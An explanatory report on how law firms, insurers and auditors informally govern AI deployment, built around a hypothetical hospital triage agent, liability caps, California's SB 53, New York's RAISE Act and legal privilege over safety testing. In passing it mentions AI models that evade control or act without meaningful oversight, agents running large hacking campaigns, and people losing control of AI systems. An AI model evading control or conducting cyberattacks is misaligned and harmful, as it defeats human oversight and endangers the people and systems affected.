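# Outside Counsel, Insurers and Auditors as Unofficial Channels of AI Risk Governance

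## How can a company's lawyers, insurers and auditors come to regulate it?

Companies get some of their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) from governments and others from private firms that they hire or buy from: the law firms that advise them, the insurers that cover their losses and the auditors that examine their systems. A company often cannot close a deal or win over a cautious customer without these firms, so their terms can work much like regulation, even though the firms cannot pass laws or levy fines. The companies affected are a handful of frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a far larger number of deployers, which use an AI system in their own business, usually one that somebody else built.

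Legal scholars call a private party in this position a gatekeeper. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examines when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but could have prevented it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Among these people, Kraakman's gatekeepers are those who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. If a fraud needs an accountant's signature, the state can try to stop it by threatening the accountant as well as the fraudster. The word is also used more loosely for any private party whose cooperation a company needs and who can withhold it when the company behaves badly, whether or not the law holds that party responsible.

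A gatekeeper that can refuse may not want to. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015), an article on the ethics of gatekeeping, points out that accountants, lawyers and bankers exist mainly to sell services for a fee, not specifically to detect or deter misconduct. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), the law professor Andrew Tuch adds that they depend financially on the clients they must monitor and may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing. This description fits insurers less well. A lawyer or an auditor collects the fee whether or not the client later hurts anyone, and loses out only if somebody sues the firm or its reputation suffers. An insurer has promised to pay for harm the client causes, so it has a direct reason to care, though only about the losses its policy covers.

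### One purchase, three gatekeepers

A hypothetical hospital group wants to buy an AI agent, a system that accepts a goal in ordinary language and acts on it with little human oversight. The agent would read patients' messages, book appointments and pass urgent cases to a nurse. A software vendor sells the agent and rents the underlying model from a frontier developer. Suppose the agent treats a message about chest tightness as routine and books a visit for three weeks later, and the patient has a heart attack before then.

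The hospital's outside counsel (lawyers at an independent firm, not its own legal staff) have to consider that patient before anyone signs. The most likely claim is negligence, meaning that the hospital owed the patient care, took less care than a reasonable hospital would have, and caused harm as a result. If a court agrees, the hospital has a liability, a legal obligation to pay. Counsel find that the vendor's contract caps what the vendor would owe at one year's fees, so the hospital would have to pay nearly all of the damages. Such caps shift risk from AI vendors to deployers across the market, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

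So counsel tell the hospital to negotiate a higher cap, to have a nurse read every message that mentions certain symptoms, and to keep records of both. The hospital can ignore this advice, and the patient's lawyers will probably never see it, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice from disclosure. The pressure to follow it comes mostly from the directors' knowledge of what could go wrong. Counsel have more power when a board or lender requires a signed legal opinion before the deal goes through, because they can decline to sign.

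Next the hospital's liability policy comes up for renewal. In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what conditions and at what price, called the premium. Some made-up numbers show how the premium can change what the hospital does. If the underwriter thinks the agent brings a 2% chance each year of a $10 million claim, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, and the premium has to cover that plus the insurer's costs and profit. If the nurse's review cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and the insurer can pass on some of the $150,000 difference as a discount. Suppose the review costs the hospital $100,000 a year. A discount of $120,000 would cover it, but if the discount is only $75,000, a hospital that considers only the insurance savings will skip the review.

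The insurer can also act more bluntly, by making the review a condition of cover, lowering the limit (the most it will pay under the policy), or adding an exclusion, a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from cover. Some of these changes may not be the insurer's choice. Insurers pass on part of their losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and a reinsurer that dislikes AI risk can shape the hospital's policy without dealing with the hospital.

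An insurer can also refuse to cover a company. How much that hurts the company depends on who else demands proof of insurance. CSIS gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude oil. Nearly all the world's major oil ports require that insurance before a ship may dock, so tankers that could not unload Iranian oil stopped taking it on, and Iran's exports plummeted. Most refusals have much smaller effects, but business customers routinely turn away suppliers who cannot show the right cover.

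The underwriter offers a discount for the nurse's review but cannot easily tell whether the nurse is really reading the messages, and the hospital has a financial incentive to say so. One version of this problem is what insurance economists call moral hazard, in which people have less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. The vendor's system is even harder to inspect. Both the hospital and its insurer would like someone independent to check.

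*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a third-party audit as an independent examination of a company's accounts, operations or compliance against established standards, often followed by certification that the company meets them. The auditor sells assurance, which is an independent professional's stated conclusion on whether something meets set criteria. A consultant may run identical tests on the same agent, but does so to help the vendor improve it and owes outsiders no conclusion. The difference matters to the hospital because a vendor can truthfully advertise that a well-known firm "worked on" its safety when the firm never judged the result. The auditor has influence over the vendor because the vendor may lose the sale without a clean report, although in this case the vendor also pays for the report.

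By the time the hospital signs, it has put a nurse in the loop and started keeping logs, and the vendor has let an outsider test its product, all without an order from any official. The prospect of a lawsuit gives the hospital reason to heed its lawyers' warning and buy insurance, and the insurer's pricing makes the auditor's evidence worth paying for. If patients could not sue, or could not prove what the agent did, most of the pressure would disappear. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that more liability for AI harms would almost certainly give insurers a larger say over which safeguards companies adopt, but they doubt that insurers would choose the right ones. The hospital's calculations also leave out harm to people who will never bring a claim. Moreira Tomei and colleagues, who favor market mechanisms, do not claim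 that these can protect society's interests on their own.

CSIS goes much further and calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States. That seems too strong a description of 2026. By the paper's own account, most business policies then in force predated generative AI and covered it only because they did not mention it, which is known as silent coverage. A deployer with such a policy may never have had to answer a question about AI. Insurers have been securing the right to exclude AI losses at later renewals, so they do have influence, but much of it is still to come. The paper also acknowledges that nobody elected these firms and that they have no duty to weigh the public interest beyond their own losses. It responds that the alternative, a comprehensive federal statute, has often proved politically impossible or out of date on arrival.

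### What public law already requires

Lawyers, insurers and auditors exert this influence alongside existing law. Negligence law applies to a hospital whether or not a computer made the mistake, and so do older sector rules such as the federal security rule for health data. There is still little law written specifically for AI, and most of what exists in the United States concerns frontier developers.

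The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the statute already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

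New York's version nearly copies California's but sets shorter deadlines. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

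Those are small sums for companies of this size. Schwarcz and Wolff describe SB 53 as limiting penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. They are right about the penalties, but the cap applies only to breaches of the statute's own duties, such as failing to report. SB 53 states that it does not limit remedies under existing law, and the New York act has a similar clause, so victims could still sue for negligence and seek far more. They could not base the claim on the New York act itself, because it creates no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Any large payouts would therefore come through ordinary lawsuits, which lawyers and insurers already handle.

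Neither statute requires an audit, but a large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could apparently meet the second requirement by saying so. Neither statute imposes any duties on the hypothetical hospital, which has never trained a model.

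Federal law adds little so far. In mid-2026, CSIS found no federal framework for AI deployment. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another law firm's alert, reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a light national standard. The order cannot itself repeal a state statute, which would take a court or Congress.

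The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Either proposal would probably give the private channels more to do, because the House bill would make audits compulsory and the Senate draft would give plaintiffs a new duty to sue over. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

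The European Union has gone further in legislation by passing a general statute on AI, the AI Act. Its duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act also sets duties for high-risk uses, such as triage of emergency patients, but the EU postponed those duties in July 2026. The European Commission had earlier withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for injured people to prove fault in court. That withdrawal may matter as much to lawyers and insurers as the delay.

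### Two meanings of catastrophe

Insurers and AI safety researchers often mean different things by "catastrophe." To an insurer, it is a rare event that causes losses of at least some hundreds of millions of dollars, with a bad hurricane as the standard example. Such events are a problem for insurers because the losses are large and the claims arrive together. Insurance works when most policyholders make no claim in a given year and their premiums pay for the few who do, but after a hurricane, everyone on the same coast may claim at once.

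AI can produce the same pattern. Suppose the developer behind the hospital's agent ships an update that makes the model worse at spotting urgent symptoms. Every clinic whose software runs on that model may acquire the same fault on the same day. Insurers call this accumulation risk, the danger that one failure causes losses at many insured companies at once. Schwarcz and Wolff compare it to the risk of an attack on Windows or Amazon's cloud service. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of underlying models account for over 80% of deployments. The paper's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance.

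In AI safety, a catastrophe usually means societal-scale harm: mass deaths, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or people losing control of an AI system. Trout and colleagues treat these risks separately and argue that covering them would take purpose-built institutions, potentially including government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the developers. So even people who want to sell AI insurance do not expect the ordinary market to cover catastrophes. In the most extreme cases, payment would no longer make sense as a remedy, because the insurer would be insolvent and many of the victims would be dead.

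The California and New York laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. That threshold is low by the standards of AI safety, and property insurers pay out on billion-dollar storms in most years. But the definition is also narrow, because the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or acts without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The faulty hospital update probably would not count, even if it killed several hundred patients around the country and ruined an insurer.

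## What do outside lawyers tell companies to do about AI risk?

Outside counsel give most of their advice in confidence, but large law firms also publish general guidance on their websites. Seven documents they issued between January and June 2026 show the standard advice. The documents came from web searches on AI governance, board oversight, contracts for AI agents and catastrophic risk, so they are not a random sample. Firms may also have changed their advice since June.

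The guidance is also marketing. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026) opens a ten-week series that leads up to an event at the firm's Palo Alto office. WilmerHale's *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes two of the firm's partners from EqualAI's playbook for boards and ends by offering the firm's help. WilmerHale's *Managing Legal Risk in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a month later, recommends the same playbook to boards without mentioning that the firm's partners appear in it. The advice may still be good, but firms that sell AI governance work have a reason to tell companies they need more of it.

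### The standard advice

Lawyers usually advise companies to start by finding out what AI they already use. MoFo tells boards to ask management for an inventory that includes tools that vendors have built into other software and "shadow AI" that employees use on their own, and then to rank the uses by risk. Lawyers at Alston & Bird recommend a similar inventory in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026).

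Five of the seven firms also recommend a committee or team to oversee AI, although WilmerHale recommends a dedicated committee only for companies that use AI heavily. MoFo's version is the most detailed. It includes legal, security, personnel and product staff with written responsibilities, regular reports (often quarterly) on error rates and incidents, and a list of events that must be reported to the board.

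Much of the remaining advice concerns vendors. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) suggests that companies ask first whether a task needs AI at all, and that they budget for independent audits of vendors' systems. Squire Patton Boggs' *What GCs Should Consider for US AI Deployment in 2026*, written for general counsel (companies' chief lawyers), proposes a contractual "circuit breaker" that pauses an AI system when it behaves unpredictably or performs too badly.

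For AI agents, the main safeguard is human review. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests requiring a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible, goes beyond its assigned work, or makes certain medical, legal or financial decisions. The firm also warns that reviewers can tire of alerts or trust the machine too much, and recommends training and regular audits to keep them attentive. The nurse who reads messages in the hypothetical hospital is this kind of safeguard, and could become inattentive or too trusting in the same way.

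Only Squire Patton Boggs mentions checking the company's insurance, and only in two sentences. Firms cover that subject in separate guides for policyholders. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* tells companies to compare their AI use with their policies before each renewal and to negotiate the removal or narrowing of any AI exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* adds that one AI failure can fall partly under several policies without any of them covering the whole loss. A board that read only the governance guidance could set up a committee and quarterly reports without learning that its liability policy no longer covered AI.

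These seven documents mostly cover harms that companies already get sued or fined over. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of an agent paying a supplier by mistake, mispricing a product, rejecting job applicants unfairly or deleting a database. Other firms add leaked personal data, copyright infringement and exaggerated claims to investors about AI. None of the seven discusses mass deaths or people losing control of an AI system.

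Cleary Gottlieb and Squire Patton Boggs both discuss AI cyberattacks as a threat to the client's own security. Cleary Gottlieb notes that agents can now run hacking campaigns on the scale of a nation state's, and Squire Patton Boggs describes Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Mayer Brown mentions a broader harm, that agents with badly designed goals could damage a market, but lists it with minor errors such as wrongly scheduled appointments.

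### Why companies follow advice that no statute spells out

WilmerHale complains that many state AI laws rely on vague ideas such as industry best practice or national and international frameworks, leaving companies to guess what the laws require. Lawyers recommend following a published standard, most often the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Lowenstein Sandler's *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest* calls the framework a "defensible structure" and lists the evidence a company should keep for each task. For example, a company that sets up an AI risk committee should keep the committee's charter and minutes, and a chart of who is responsible for what.

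Much of the NIST framework's appeal is that using it makes a company's decisions more "defensible" in court. Suppose the hospital's patient sues, and a court has to decide what a reasonable hospital would have done with an AI agent. There are few earlier cases to consult. The patient's lawyer can cite the framework and ask why the hospital ignored it, or the hospital's lawyer can produce records showing that it did not ignore it. Courts generally accept an industry's common practice as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof, so the records would help the hospital without guaranteeing that it wins. Mayer Brown points out that records created after an incident are less persuasive.

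Lawyers who advise companies to follow industry norms can help create those norms. WilmerHale tells companies to benchmark themselves against emerging industry norms, and Debevoise's *AI and Board Oversight* (2025) lists peer benchmarking among three issues for boards. If enough hospitals adopt the NIST framework because their lawyers recommend it, a hospital without it starts to look careless, even though no legislature required it. Practices that a company can document spread most easily this way. Minutes prove that a committee met, but they are weak evidence of whether the nurse reads the messages.

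Directors also have a personal reason to listen, because shareholders can sue them over a failure of oversight under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. MoFo explains that directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting risks, or if they set one up and consciously ignore its warnings. In the 2021 *Boeing* case, shareholders alleged that the board had no formal system for monitoring safety. MoFo concludes that occasional updates from management may not be enough when a risk is "mission critical." It reads the 2024 *TransUnion* decision to mean that directors who set up a reporting system and then neglect it may still be liable if they acted in bad faith.

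Directors can show good faith most simply by asking for regular reports and having the minutes record their discussion. MoFo recommends both, and Debevoise suggests periodic briefings on major AI projects in the company's core business. Managers cannot write these reports until they know where the company uses AI, so a rule about directors' liability indirectly leads companies to inventory their AI uses.

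Estimates of how many boards have done this vary because they measure different things. The Law360 article cites a review by the investor adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which found that only 245 of 3,048 US companies (8%) disclosed any board-level oversight of AI. WilmerHale cites a 2025 survey in which 36% of boards had a formal AI governance framework. Latham & Watkins' *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have given AI oversight to a specific committee. None of these figures shows that lawyers' advice was the cause, since investors and insurers also ask about AI.

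### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The contract between vendor and deployer decides how they split the cost of a failure, and vendors usually write the first draft. Clifford Chance finds that suppliers typically sell the software "as is," exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability, against 81% for online software in general. So the cap is an old practice in the software industry. AI vendors differ more in what they promise, with 17% warranting that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% for online software. Mack does not state how many AI contracts the comparison covered.

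Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are one such contract from a frontier developer. They cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except under some promises about third-party lawsuits. The customer must also judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose, including where a person should review them.

Suppose the hospital pays its vendor $300,000 a year on similar terms, and the patient wins $10 million from the hospital. Even if the vendor's software alone caused the mistake, the hospital can recover at most 3% of its loss. Some customers negotiate a "supercap," which an article in the National Law Review describes as a multiple of the ordinary cap for particular kinds of harm. A supercap of five times the annual fees would still leave the hospital with at least $8.5 million of the loss, and it would need a multiple of about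 33 to recover the full amount.

| Invented loss | Most the vendor would owe | Left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to a patient, cap of one year's fees | $300,000 | $9.7 million |
| $10 million to a patient, supercap of five years' fees | $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| $2 million to a publisher, uncapped copyright indemnity | $2 million | Nothing |

The hospital might recover even less than the cap, since a vendor that sold its product "as is" can argue that it broke no promise. But the cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the patient can try suing the vendor or the model's developer directly. Clifford Chance also notes that some jurisdictions do not let a supplier exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

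The gap grows when one fault reaches many customers. If 50 hospitals each lost $10 million to the same bad model update, their losses would total $500 million, but the vendor would owe them at most $15 million combined. If the vendor pays the developer $2 million a year for the model, the developer would owe the vendor no more than $2 million, or 0.4% of the hospitals' losses. Unless patients sue the developer themselves, it would bear the smallest share of the loss even though it is best placed to fix the model.

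Anthropic treats copyright claims very differently. It promises to cover a paying customer's legal costs and damages if someone claims that the customer's use of the model, its outputs or its training data violates intellectual property rights. This promise, called an indemnity, is not subject to the 12-month cap. If the agent wrote a patient leaflet that copied a publisher's text, an indemnity like this could cover the whole $2 million. But Anthropic makes the promise to its customer, which in this example would be the software vendor. The hospital is protected only if the vendor makes a similar promise, and according to Mack, 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against such claims.

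Anthropic's indemnity also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's own inputs or changes, from combining the model with other technology, or from a use that the customer should have known was infringing. A hospital that pasted in a publisher's leaflet and asked for a new version might therefore lose its protection. The indemnity leaves out some patent and trademark claims as well. In return, the customer promises, with no cap on its liability, to defend Anthropic against third parties' claims over the customer's inputs or over uses that break Anthropic's rules.

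Singling out copyright makes some sense, because only the developer knows what it trained the model on. But a hospital cannot inspect how the model produces its medical answers either, and the standard terms leave the risk of wrong answers with the hospital.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that sophisticated buyers are asking for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to outcomes, and that vendors are slowly making concessions where AI does critical work. A small clinic buying a standard product may be unable to negotiate at all. Clifford Chance advises companies with weak contractual protection to consider keeping high-stakes decisions away from the AI agent and to require human review of important ones. A cap on the vendor's liability can therefore make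 the deployer more careful, though it also weakens the vendor's reason to improve the product.

### Do lawyers exaggerate the risk, or miss it?

Lawyers have overstated a new legal threat before. In the late twentieth century, many US state courts began to let fired employees argue that their employer had made an implied contract, for instance through a staff handbook, not to dismiss them without good cause. Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger (1992), in *Professional Construction of Law*, used published court cases from six states to estimate the risk to employers, and found that articles in law and personnel journals greatly inflated it. They concluded that the legal and personnel professions help spread new practices among employers, who may be responding more to the professions' picture of the law than to the law itself.

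Published cases are an imperfect measure because they leave out claims that employers quietly settled. In *The Costs of Wrongful Discharge Laws*, Autor, Donohue and Schwab later compared changes in employment between states whose courts had adopted such doctrines and states whose courts had not. They found that the implied-contract doctrine lowered the share of the population in work by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. The employment figures can't show whether the doctrine cost employers more than the published cases suggest or whether employers hired fewer people because they believed the inflated warnings.

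Some AI guidance does look inflated in the same way. California's SB 53 imposes duties only on companies that train frontier models, yet Troutman Pepper Locke's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) recommends that even companies that do not use these models build compliance programs with the law in mind. In Law360, Alston & Bird's lawyers tell directors to find out whether their company is among the 9% that have adopted an AI governance framework or the 91% that have not. But the 9% comes from the ISS review, which counted only companies that reported an AI policy, and many others may have one without reporting it.

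The warnings about directors' liability also have little case law behind them. In January 2026 WilmerHale quoted its partner Jessica Lewis as saying that boards which assess their governance and learn about AI "will meet Delaware's oversight standards." By May, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, acknowledged that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI and that the law remained unsettled. Oversight claims of any kind rarely get far. Yehonatan Shiman wrote on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog that a suit against Meta's directors and officers was perhaps the first oversight suit involving a public company director to reach trial, in July 2025, 29 years after *Caremark*.

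The threat does have some basis, though. Investors filed 17 proposed class actions about AI in 2025, almost a tenth of all federal securities filings, according to Law360. In March 2026, a shareholder of the AI cloud company CoreWeave brought an oversight suit in New Jersey. Still, the 17 class actions amount to about one for every 180 companies in the ISS review, and they concern what companies told investors about AI's abilities or costs, not injuries to the public. Some firms are also measured in their advice. WilmerHale warns against needlessly elaborate governance where AI plays a small part in the business, and MoFo acknowledges that the *Caremark* standard is hard for shareholders to meet. On this evidence, the guidance exaggerates the risk in places, but measuring by how much would require repeating the 1992 comparison for AI claims.

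Even that comparison would miss cases where lawyers understate a risk. Edelman and colleagues used court cases to measure the real risk, which makes sense for wrongful dismissal. But a catastrophe that has never happened has produced no cases, so lawyers who ignore it would look accurate. The same guidance can therefore overstate the chance of a shareholder suit and understate the chance of a disaster. When Bennett Jones' *Boards Must Oversee AI Risk* warns of "existential" risk, it means that competitors with better AI could destroy the company's business. Frantz Ward's *Governance First*, which is not one of the seven, raises the possibility of AI systems that improve themselves, but describes the result partly as *Caremark* exposure for the board.

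Lawyers advising a hospital on a scheduling agent can mostly be excused for not discussing catastrophic risk, since the hospital can do little about it. Frontier developers can do a great deal, and their lawyers do discuss it once a statute requires it. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a Skadden memo with a notice that it counts as advertising, sets out SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in full. It advises developers to check whether the law applies, draft the required safety framework, prepare to report incidents and revise employment agreements to protect whistleblowers. It also warns that publishing a framework may expose a developer to claims under California's false advertising law, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises modest.

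## Does legal advice lead companies to learn more about their risks, or less?

In published guidance, law firms tell companies to test their AI systems and keep records of the results. In private, the same lawyers must consider who else might read them. If a test shows a product is dangerous and the company keeps selling it, the report becomes some of the best evidence an injured person could have. Lawyers can sometimes keep such a report out of court. Defenders of that secrecy believe companies look harder for problems when nobody can use the findings against them. Critics believe lawyers keep the findings secret by limiting who reads them, or by making sure nobody writes them down.

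### How a test becomes confidential

If the heart patient sues the hypothetical hospital, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. The hospital can withhold some of this information under two rules. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains how both rules apply to outside experts.

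Attorney-client privilege can also cover a technical consultant whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An opposing party's lawyers can overcome this protection if they have a substantial need for the material and cannot get an equivalent without undue hardship.

Suppose the hospital's outside counsel expect a lawsuit and hire a firm to test the agent. The firm sends the agent 500 messages describing heart symptoms, and it treats 30 of them (6%) as routine. The firm reports this to counsel, who advise the hospital's managers.

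| Item | Can the patient's lawyers usually get it? |
|---|---|
| Counsel's memo on what the 6% means for the case | No |
| The testing firm's report to counsel | Often not, unless the hospital would have ordered the same test anyway |
| The agent's log of the patient's messages | Yes |
| The hospital's own routine accuracy checks | Yes |
| A nurse's memory of earlier mistakes | Yes, by questioning the nurse |

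Neither rule protects the underlying facts, and the hospital cannot make a log secret by emailing it to a lawyer. The patient's lawyers could hire their own expert to repeat the test, and might find the same 6%. But the expert would need the same version of the agent, which may no longer exist if the vendor has updated the model, so plaintiffs may have trouble recovering facts about an AI system even when they are entitled to them.

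The hospital also can't show a jury the favorable parts of counsel's advice and withhold the rest, because a party that reveals part of a privileged communication to gain an advantage in a lawsuit can lose protection for all of it. A company that wants to show customers a test therefore has to run it outside privilege. It could first run a private test through counsel, fix the faults, and then commission a second test for the public. The company would learn more from two tests than from one, but its customers would see only the better result.

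### The argument for secrecy

The US Supreme Court set out much of the argument for attorney-client privilege for companies in *Upjohn* (1981), which protected conversations between a company's lawyers and employees below top management. The justices reasoned that companies "constantly go to lawyers to find out how to obey the law," and that an uncertain privilege is little better than none. An engineer who suspects that a model could help someone build a weapon may speak more frankly to a lawyer if the conversation stays private. A lawyer who knows the full extent of the problem is better able to press for a fix.

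Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, rely on *Upjohn* in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta in a dispute over its lawyers' advice. They argue that lawyers who review drafts make them more accurate, for instance by keeping one employee's guess from reading like the company's conclusion. But one of their examples of routine advice is a legal manual's suggestion that counsel tell staff to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute." That may be sensible in a contract dispute, but when the dispute is about whether a product hurts people, those memos may also be how engineers warn managers.

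Privilege helps a company most when it finds a danger and doesn't fix it quickly. If the hospital sees the 6% and switches the agent off that afternoon, it may be happy to show the report to a jury, but if it keeps the agent running for six months to save money, it will badly want the report hidden. Some delays are honest, such as when a fault takes months to repair, and counsel can't know when they commission a test how the company will end up responding.

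### What lawyers did after data breaches

The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how a hacker got in. They found that companies often call a lawyer first after an attack, even when the attack raises few legal questions. These lawyers, many of whom market themselves as "breach coaches," then hire the investigators and direct the company's own staff. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside counsel directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

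A court ruling that year made the lawyers more cautious. In 2019 the bank Capital One had discovered a theft of data on 100 million customers and hired the law firm Debevoise the next day. The bank and Debevoise then brought in the security firm Mandiant to investigate at Debevoise's direction. Mandiant wrote a report on which defences had failed and how to fix them, and Debevoise passed it to the bank's legal department, its board and certain technical employees. When customers sued, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different without a lawsuit. The court found it significant that Capital One had Mandiant under contract before the breach and that technical and management staff had received the report.

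Those same facts probably made the report more useful, since Mandiant had a prior relationship with the bank and the readers included people who could repair the bank's systems. According to the interviews, many lawyers responded by making later investigations less useful. They hired investigators who did not know the client's networks, restricted direct conversation between investigators and client, and told investigators not to recommend improvements. They increasingly asked for no final report, especially when the findings suggested that the client's security had been poor to begin with, so the companies with the most to learn were the most likely to get nothing in writing. One investigator worked with a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and did not know the security standards for payment cards.

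Insurers helped put lawyers in charge of responding to breaches. The early breaches that companies had to report mostly exposed personal data, and legal fees and settlements were among the largest costs, so insurers brought lawyers in early. They kept doing so for ransomware attacks, which lead to lawsuits less often. This has left insurers with less information, because lawyers routinely refuse to give them written accounts of a breach for fear of losing privilege. Schwarcz and Wolff add that even the lawyers insurers supply sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards the victim had. Without this information, an insurer can't tell which safeguards to require of its other customers, so saving money on one claim makes later ones harder to prevent.

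Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how many later breaches they caused. Investigators also have their own reasons to resent lawyers' control. The study found only limited evidence that worries about confidentiality affect security work before a breach, when the law is fairly clear that most documents are not protected. Companies apparently kept testing their defences without a promise of secrecy, which weakens the argument that they need one. The finding also suggests that lawyers may do little harm to routine AI testing before an incident.

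The proposed remedies differ mainly in how much outsiders would see. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* calls on Congress to create a new privilege that would encourage thorough investigations after a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues would also protect these investigations, whether or not a lawyer ran them, but would require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis in return. Without that disclosure, a stronger privilege could help the hacked company learn without informing its insurers or other potential victims.

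### Meta's research on teenagers

Meta's lawyers advised on research into harm from the company's own products, which is closer to what AI developers study than a data breach is. The District of Columbia was suing Meta under D.C. consumer protection law, and in October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four internal Meta documents in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In the documents, dated November 2022 to July 2023, Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them.

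According to the order, two of the four documents relayed advice to remove material showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation the researchers planned to give Meta's executives about harmful content.

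Judge Williams assumed that the documents were privileged but applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege when a communication furthers a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. Meta already faced related lawsuits when its lawyers gave the advice. Williams quoted an old remark that about half of a decent lawyer's practice is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop," and concluded that Meta's counsel had instead helped to obscure its possible liability. Williams found only probable cause and expressly left open whether Meta had committed any misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

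Two California courts reviewed the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the federal judge's reasoning. The lawyers' comments had changed the slides but apparently not the wording of the study proposal. All the earlier versions still existed, so nobody had destroyed evidence, and the judge ordered Meta to produce them. The state court in Los Angeles held that advice about the direction of research, how to describe it and whether to publish it is privileged, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

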